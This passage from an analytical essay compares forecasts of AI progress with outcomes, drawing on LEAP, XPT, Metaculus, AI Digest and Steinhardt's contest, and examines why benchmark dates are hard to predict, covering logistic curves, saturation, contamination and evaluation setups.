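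In November 2026, three years after the survey, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved with AI. The survey's forecast of 2050 was 24 years too late, an error of almost nine-tenths of the 27 years it predicted. The proof may not strictly meet the survey's wording, depending on how much people contributed. But even if AI needed another ten years to solve such a problem alone, the forecast would still be 14 years too late.

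A newer group of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), was closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, runs the panel and puts questions every month to AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered between August and September 2025. One question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one.

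*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or lower, and another quarter put it at 81% or higher. The website AIgazine gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. The proof came about fourteen months after the survey closed. The question allows for human involvement, which largely removes the doubt about wording.

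On the Brier scale, where lower is better, a 60% forecast of something that happens scores 0.16, and a 20% forecast scores 0.64. The researchers in 2023 and the experts in 2025 both thought the most likely date was much later than the actual one, though a single event is weak evidence.

The next table compares some milestones on which forecasters were early, late or about right. For the 2016 forecasts, it uses the date by which the median researcher thought the milestone had an even chance of being reached. The poker milestone was reached in 2019, when a program called Pluribus played better than leading professionals. The other outcomes for the 2016 forecasts are Levermore's judgements as of February 2023, so the actual errors could be larger than those shown.

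| Milestone | Forecast made | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years late |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2019 | About 2019 | Roughly none |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2016 | 2020 | Not by February 2023 | Over 2 years late |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video alone | 2016 | 2021 | Not by February 2023 | Over 1 year late |
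| Fold laundry as well as shop staff | 2016 | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | About 1 year late or more |
| Write simple Python programs | 2016 | 2026 | By February 2023 | Over 3 years early |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2016 | 2026 | By February 2023 | Over 3 years early |
| Solve a long-standing open mathematical problem | 2023 | 2050 | November 2026, with AI | Up to 24 years early |

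In this table, "late" means the milestone came after the forecast date, and "early" means it came before. Chess came later than Simon expected, and mathematics came much sooner than the 2023 researchers expected. These are the two largest errors in the table, and they are in opposite directions, so moving every forecast later or every forecast earlier would have made one of them worse.

### Forecasts with nearer deadlines

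Many of LEAP's questions concern 2030 or 2040, but some are about the near future. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast AI systems' *time horizon* at the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, makes the measurements. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public for the end of the year.

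On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than the public expected by December and 18 minutes less than the experts expected. The 18-minute gap looks small, but the experts' error in timing was large, because on a logarithmic scale almost nine-tenths of the growth that the median expert expected over eight months arrived in less than three weeks. One unusually strong model can produce a jump like this, so the experts may have been about right on the average pace and unlucky with the timing. With more than seven months left in the year, though, their forecast looked likely to be too low.

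The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that forecasts from an earlier round were also too low for a set of hard programming problems. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the problems.

The panel has raised its estimate of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, it rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their rating little, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

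The panel's long-range dates are no easier to interpret than those of the older surveys. The median expert expects *artificial general intelligence* in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. LEAP defines this as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical parts of their jobs, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is easier to achieve than HLMI, which also covers physical work and has to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The respondents were different, and LEAP's question depends on when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which may add some years. Even so, it is hard to reconcile a later date for an easier goal with any shared view of how AI will develop.

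Other recent comparisons also find that forecasters expected too little progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked a range of predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that interpreting a company leader's "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have been quite accurate. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and found that his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low.

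*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in a 2022 tournament. But people did better at predicting particular test scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecasts mostly accurate.

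## Comparisons that separate subject from method

Hardware forecasters have mostly extended trends and AI forecasters have mostly given opinions, so their records alone can't show whether subject or method explains the difference in accuracy. To help separate the two, researchers can keep the method the same by asking the same people about both hardware and AI abilities, or keep the subject the same by using both methods to forecast a single quantity.

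### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the platform Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prize money. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing, the number of research papers in various fields, and economic indicators such as the share prices of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one probability distribution per question. The results here use that distribution as it stood when each question closed, between four months and two years before its answer was due.

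Across all 69 questions, the forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but they were biased within particular subjects. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected. In 15 of the 32 benchmark questions, the result fell in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, where a well-calibrated forecaster would expect eight. Results on the computing questions were lower than expected, with eight of the ten below the median forecast. Forecasters also overestimated the number of research papers.

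Metaculus measures its log score for numerical questions against a baseline that spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range. A score of 0 is no better than that baseline, and each extra point means twice as much probability on the true answer. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Averaging the published scores by subject gives this:

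| Kind of question | Questions | Mean log score | Median log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Computing | 10 | −0.60 | 0.87 |
| Computing, without the two on graphics processor prices | 8 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Research papers | 17 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 1.21 | 1.70 |

Computing had the worst mean score of any subject, because of two questions about how much graphics processor performance a dollar would buy. For June 2021, only four months ahead, forecasters expected 63 points per dollar on a standard graphics test, but the actual figure was 41. For January 2022, they expected 69 and the figure was 23. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed prices up.

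I would keep those two questions in the comparison because shortages are a normal reason for hardware price forecasts to fail, as happened with memory prices in 2025 and 2026. Someone who considers the shortage a passing shock, and so weak evidence of how well people forecast computing, could exclude them. The computing forecasts would then score slightly better than the benchmark ones.

Most of the other computing questions were about the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. These machines mainly run scientific simulations, and some have no graphics processors, so the questions provide little information about computing for AI. Two questions, however, were about the largest AI training run. The median forecast for February 2023 was about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.8 times the recorded answer of 2.7 × 10²⁴. At the fivefold yearly growth rate since 2020, that error is equivalent to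 between four and five months of growth. Even this comparison may be unfair to the forecasters, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 but released it only in March 2023, so the largest run was probably bigger than anyone outside the company could record at the time.

The benchmark average also depends on four of the 32 questions, which each scored above 5. In all four, the record barely moved and forecasters had put a lot of probability on that outcome. The other 28 average 0.04, hardly better than spreading the probability evenly.

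Many of these misses were at least partly errors of method, because forecasters gave too little weight to an available trend. On COCO, a test in which programs locate objects in photographs, they expected the record to stay almost unchanged at about 57.4 points until June 2021, but a new paper raised it to 58.7 about a month after the question closed. That rise looks ordinary on a chart of several years of COCO records. Forecasts for PASCAL-Context, another image test, went wrong in the same way, as people saw some months pass without a new record and lowered their expectations.

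Extrapolation did not always help, though. Forecasters expected the growth in papers on language processing to continue and predicted about 9,600 for the year to January 2022, but researchers posted about 8,100.

The evenly spread baseline depends on the range that the question's author chose, so a score of 0.8 on a benchmark question doesn't reflect exactly the same skill as 0.8 on a supercomputer question. Many questions ask about the same benchmark at a different date, so the 32 questions provide less information than 32 unrelated ones would. The comparison with the rest of the site is also harsh, because many of these questions closed more than a year before they were resolved, which is unusually early for Metaculus. However, forecasts that looked further ahead did not score significantly worse.

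### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, covered a wider range of subjects. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate change and other risks. They worked in teams and exchanged written arguments before settling on their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

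The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results. MATH contains competition problems for school students, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
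| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we read these as the chances of doing at least this well, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50%. Both groups were far below that, and the superforecasters were further below it than the experts.

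*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier sign of such a bias. In a contest that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH and other benchmarks. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

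The XPT participants used the same procedure to forecast AI and climate technology, but they expected too little from AI and too much from climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups expected machines to capture 0.60 and 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the total was 0.01 million.

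#### The computing questions

Participants in the tournament also answered questions about computing hardware, where the record of trend extrapolation should have made forecasting easier. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with later estimates and with forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had expected a $1 billion training run by 2025.

The median superforecaster expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of computation. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts the experts' median at $60 million. The experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion, which made them less accurate.

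The superforecasters' figure was too low before the forecasts were two years old. Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4 in 2022 at about $50 million, although the forecasters could hardly have known about a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year* later settled its first yearly question at $178 million. If we take that as the figure for 2024, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of five. Epoch AI has measured 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs, and at that rate the error equals about 16 months of growth on a forecast that looked a little over two years ahead.

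Their longer-range forecasts were even further below the trend. Hadshar calculates that the medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, which would bring the largest run to about $300 million in 2050. Spending that grows 3.5-fold a year doubles in less than seven months.

Teams that gave low figures usually multiplied their estimate of the current cost by a modest factor. They argued that training costs had been stable at about $10 million for some years, that earlier growth could not last, and that large companies were cutting costs. Some thought that a shortage of training text would keep language models small. Others correctly expected competition between rich companies to drive spending up, but their view did not determine the median forecast.

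The forecast of price-performance was worse. The median superforecaster expected a dollar to buy about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the best graphics processors already provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2023, six times as much and well above the top of the superforecasters' 90% range. Price-performance doubles about every two years, so a factor of six is roughly five years of progress.

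An error of that size over two years must come from a wrong starting point, because the quantity only doubles in that time and misjudging its growth rate couldn't produce so large a gap. Hadshar reports that some forecasters worked from outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that computation would cost more in future than it already did. Part of the gap may also come from definitions, since the tournament's question covered the retail price of a widely used processor and ignored some efficiency gains specific to machine learning. But anyone who had looked up a recent price and assumed no progress would probably have come closer.

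The sample was small, since only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each computing question and five or six of the respondents were AI experts. The result is still a clear example of judgement failing to predict a hardware quantity with a long and fairly steady trend.

### AI Digest's 2025 survey

In a more recent survey, forecasts of benchmark results were more accurate than financial forecasts. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI helped to analyse the results.

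| Quantity | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
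| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The annualised revenue figure is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. According to Epoch AI, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer for each benchmark, but only 58% did for revenue.

The revenue result is evidence against the idea that a smooth dollar figure must be easier to predict than a test score. It does not directly compare hardware with abilities, because revenue is neither. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, but it grew about 4.8-fold. At that pace the companies would have passed the forecast $16 billion around the start of August, five months early. If the Cybench score had risen in a straight line from 35% to 82%, it would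 have passed the forecast 62% in late July, early by a similar amount.

Both of these large underestimates started from old information. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The organisers gave 35% as the best Cybench score because they did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. Better figures would have reduced the errors but not removed them. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

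The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it combined two groups whose errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% when the previous best was 2%. That score exceeded the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards overreacted slightly, and their forecasts were on average too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters from before the announcement and 275 from after it. With a different mix, the overall median would have been less accurate.

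The respondents were also unusual. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore don't support the idea that respondents did well on benchmarks simply because they always expect rapid progress. They also overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

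One good year is also weak evidence of lasting skill. Cotra finished third in the 2025 survey, but by early March 2026 her January forecast of AI systems' time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*.

### One quantity, two methods

The best direct test of judgement against extrapolation comes from energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) studied six energy technologies that had both cost records and earlier expert forecasts. The experts gave their forecasts through *elicitation*, a structured interview or survey in which they provide a range of values with probabilities attached. The researchers also ran hindcasts from various past years with four models, some based on time (Moore's law) and some on cumulative output (Wright's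 law). They checked all the forecasts against costs in 2019.

The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Overconfidence was one of the experts' problems, and their ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the models'.

Even so, both methods overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. The researchers think this was probably because policies and markets changed the whole energy sector at once. Neither the fitted trends nor the expert panels had allowed for this, so changing the method removed only part of the error.

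The sample is small, and the technologies are related, so a single change in policy could affect several at once. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in all or most cases. Experts may be the only source of information about a technology too new to have a cost record.

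Experts can be more useful when they judge a technology's design and leave a formula to calculate how fast its cost will fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They ask experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising. They then use the cost records of similar technologies to convert these ratings into a rate of cost decline. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

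The XPT allows a similar comparison over many subjects. Its organisers scored the participants against two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

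This result partly reflects the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The no-change rule must have failed badly on MATH and MMLU, where scores rose steeply. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the comparison for all the questions together, so its results don't show how far the trend rule would have beaten people on the AI questions alone.

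We can roughly estimate what a trend would have predicted for one of the computing questions. By 2022, analysts had estimated that training computation was doubling about every six months, which makes it 16 times larger after two years. If the price of computation halves over the same period, the cost of the largest run grows eightfold. Some XPT teams believed that the cost at the time was $10 million, which would give $80 million for 2024. If the true figure was $178 million, this extrapolation is too low by a factor of 2.2, while the superforecasters' $35 million was too low by a factor of five. Extrapolation would therefore have removed about half of their error on a logarithmic scale.

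### How much each comparison explains

When the same people forecast both hardware and AI abilities, the hardware forecasts lose most of their advantage. In the Metaculus tournament, computing forecasts had a slightly better median score than benchmark forecasts but a much worse mean score. In the XPT, forecasts of price-performance and training costs were wrong by factors of five or six within about two years. This evidence suggests that the subject explains little of the difference in accuracy, at least over short periods.

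The subject seems to affect the direction of the errors. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in the Metaculus tournament, in Steinhardt's contest and in the XPT, and only AI Digest's respondents came close to getting it right overall. Forecasts of computing erred in different directions, mostly too high on Metaculus and too low in the XPT. A consistent bias is easier to correct than errors that vary in direction, though some forecasters may already have corrected their bias on benchmarks by 2025.

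Changing the method made more difference. Models beat experts for five of six energy technologies, and a simple trend would have halved the error on training costs. If these cases are typical, much of hardware's better record comes from forecasters' habit of extending current data. But energy costs are more like hardware prices than AI abilities, so we can't tell from the comparison by Meng and colleagues how much extrapolation would improve a capability forecast.

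None of these comparisons covers periods as long as those over which the old predictions about AI went wrong. In those predictions, the effect of the subject is hard to separate from the effect of the method, because forecasters such as Simon used judgement on a subject with no data to extrapolate.

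## Why the date of a benchmark score is hard to predict

Unlike Simon, today's forecasters have plenty of data on machine abilities, because developers test each new model on *benchmarks* (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and publish the scores. Extending a series of scores gives far less reliable dates than extending a series of transistor counts, though the two series look much alike. One reason is that a score must lie between 0% and 100%.

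### The shape of the curve

On many benchmarks, scores stay near zero for a while, climb quickly and then level off near the top. The simplest curve with this shape is the logistic:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₅₀)))

Here s is the score as a fraction, t₅₀ is the date when it reaches 50%, and k sets the speed of the climb. Rearranging gives a straight line:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t₅₀)

The left side is the *log-odds* of a right answer, which is 0 at a score of 50%, −2.9 at 5% and +2.9 at 95%. If progress is logistic, the log-odds follow a straight line over time, which a forecaster can extend as they would for the logarithm of a transistor count. Here k is the equivalent of the drift.

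As on a hardware chart, the slope converts a small error of level into an error of date:

date error ≈ level error ÷ rate of change

On a logistic curve, a score s rises at a rate of k × s × (1 − s), where k is a constant. This rate is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. If k is 0.53 a year, a score of 50% rises 13 points a year, so an error of one point moves the date by less than a month. At 3% or 97%, the score rises only 1.5 points a year, and the same error moves the date by about eight months.

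Scores near 0% or 100% therefore contain little information about how fast a capability is improving. At this speed, a rise from 1% to 5% takes about three years, and so does a rise from 30% to 70%. Both reflect the same underlying progress, but the first is only four points and is easy to mistake for noise.

Extrapolating from low scores makes the problem worse. Suppose the best score on a test is 3% one year and 5% the next. The log-odds have risen from −3.48 to −2.94, so k is 0.53, and the score should reach 50% after another 5.5 years. If the first score was really 2%, k is 0.95 and the wait is 3.1 years; if it was 4%, the wait is 12.6 years. On a test with 500 questions, one percentage point is five questions, and the standard error of a 3% score is about 0.8 points. Sampling noise can therefore move the forecast by years, even if progress follows the logistic curve exactly.

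### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 the best score on MATH, the set of competition problems, was 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose group had created the benchmark, commissioned the platform Hypermind to collect forecasts for it and three other tests, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each test. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

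*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. For June 2022, the forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the predicted distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video-recognition test, but slower than expected on a test that uses images altered to fool the program.

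The MATH forecast was off by three years. Forecasters had expected a score just above 50% in June 2025, less than four years after the contest opened. Even that forecast seemed high to Steinhardt when he first saw it. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate forecast of the 2026 score. The 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026.

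A logistic curve through 6.9% in August 2021 and the forecast of 12.7% for June 2022 reaches 50% around the start of 2025, close to what the forecasters predicted, so they had not simply drawn a straight line. Their error came from one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% in a single step. Google published the result on the day the forecasts closed. If they had closed a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high.

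A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that forecasters should have looked at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters could not have predicted Minerva from that history, but it was a good reason to give large jumps more than a tiny probability.

The next round went better for some forecasters. By June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his own forecasts, registered in July 2022. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated MATH and slightly underestimated MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's range included the MATH result but missed MMLU badly for the second year running. Its median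 for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing systems would already have given 74.2%.

Steinhardt had also published his reasoning. Most of the sources of improvement he listed for MATH did contribute, but he forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data. He points out that two questions are a small sample.

The dates of MATH scores were hard to predict because the rate of progress kept changing. The best score by January 2025 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021). In log-odds, the record rose by 3.0 a year up to June 2022, 0.8 a year over the following year, and 1.4 a year over the next eighteen months. A forecaster who had measured k perfectly in either of the first two periods would have had the wrong value for the next.

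### From release to saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes the best systems. Several of the tests that developers cite most have become saturated within two or three years.

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. According to CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks*, specialists score about 65% in their own field, and the best model had reached 91.9% by April 2026. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to fix, came out in August 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0% on it (Digital Applied, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* covers three generations of ARC-AGI, a series of tests built on unfamiliar puzzles. The first two use static visual puzzles, while the third puts the system into small games without giving it the rules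 or the goal.

AI Catalog's *Claude Fable 5 achieves 88% accuracy on FrontierMath* describes results on the benchmark's hardest tier, where Anthropic's flagship model at the start of 2026 scored below 10%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a top score of 55.5% on that exam, which has 2,500 questions from specialists in hundreds of fields.

| Benchmark | Released | Top score | Date of score | Age of the test at that date |
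|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 86.4% | March 2023 | 2.5 years |
| MATH | March 2021 | 94.8% | January 2025 | 3.8 years |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 91.9% | April 2026 | 2.4 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 95.0% | June 2026 | 1.8 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 98.5% | November 2026 | 7 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 95.8% | November 2026 | 1.7 years |
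| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% | November 2026 | 8 months |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | July 2025 | 88% | June 2026 | 11 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 55.5% | Summer 2026 | 1.5 years |

MMLU also has a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) lists Fable 5's scores as 91.5% on MMLU-Pro and 87.8%, plus or minus 5.2 points, on FrontierMath. If that margin is a standard error, the FrontierMath score is based on only about forty problems.

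Past saturation times don't predict the next one well, because those in the table range from eight months to several years. A fitted curve sometimes does better. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, as R&D World reports. By 24 July the record was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). A logistic curve through those two scores reaches 97% in the second half of November, and a model passed 97% on 13 October, about five weeks earlier. Halving the starting score to 0.25% moves the predicted date by only about two weeks, because the July score was already well up the curve.

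The same method would have failed for Humanity's Last Exam. The best models scored under 10% when it came out in January 2025, and There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a score of 44.4% that July. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 90% around the start of 2026, but the top score was still 55.5% in the summer of 2026. Some of the slowdown may come from differences in testing, since AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the same July model at 50.7%.

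The most systematic study of saturation, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks were saturated. For each benchmark, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then calculated an index, e^(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and the study counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was 0.7 or above.

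Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant by itself, but in a regression on many properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to show much.

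The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. A 500-question test on which the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 90% is therefore treated as having 22 questions, which gives it an index of 0.88 and classes it as saturated. With all 500 questions, its index would be 0.06. The researchers report that using the full number would have put more than four-fifths of the benchmarks in a different category but changed their order little. The index also doesn't distinguish between tests on which the leading models all score near the maximum and tests on which they all score similarly low, so some of the 29 may still have plenty of room for progress.

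### How people choose the questions

Scores on new benchmarks tend to start low because designers want questions that current systems get wrong. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. Once systems solve a test, people replace it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped saturated tests from its index and added new ones, including 71 unpublished physics problems on which the best model then scored 11.6%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 a year and a day after ARC-AGI-2.

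This selection starts each series at the part of the curve where dates are most uncertain, and ends it just as forecasters have built up a decent record. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, the standard deviation of a forecast five years ahead is about 1.7 times as large with two years of data as with twenty, even when the underlying trend is equally steady. Chip forecasters would have the same trouble if the industry switched to a new measure every two years instead of continuing to count transistors.

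Filtering can also make early progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. If the model fails when the organisers try the question, the question goes into the test, but the same model still has an even chance of getting it right next time. Scores on a filtered test can therefore rise a little even if the models don't improve.

Someone who reads only about the newest tests will keep seeing AI score close to zero. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the contest's winning team scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% a year later. By then, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-2 was nearly solved too, although every leading model had scored below 1% on it in March.

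### What else changes a score

Some benchmarks have a ceiling below 100% because they mark correct answers wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had released eighteen months earlier, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. Those tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a system that fixed every bug correctly but could not guess what the faulty tests required would score no more than about 84%.

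Fable 5 nevertheless scored 95% four months later. A model that has seen the original solution can pass even a faulty test, and the solutions to these tasks are public. OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was this kind of *contamination*, where test material gets into a model's training data. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended. The two tests also differ in difficulty, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

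The same benchmark shows that the pace of progress near the top of the curve can be misleading. OpenAI noted that progress had slowed, as the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If the log-odds had kept rising at that pace, the score would have taken about two more years to reach 95%, but it got there in under four months. Faulty questions and contamination are also common in other benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers and overlap with training data.

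Scores also depend on which tools a model may use during the test. Soon after Steinhardt's second round closed, a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code, well above the official record of 69.6%. The Metaculus question's rules did not clearly exclude this. Another commenter replied that the designers had meant to forbid calculators, because a short script can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without tools and 51.4% with web search and code.

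A similar dispute arose over ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material instead of losing it. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

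The gap was even wider for the next model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models. Whether the benchmark was solved in September 2026 therefore depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra also used an adapter when it scored 100% in November. A forecaster asked for the date of a 95% score would have had to predict which setup the judges would accept.

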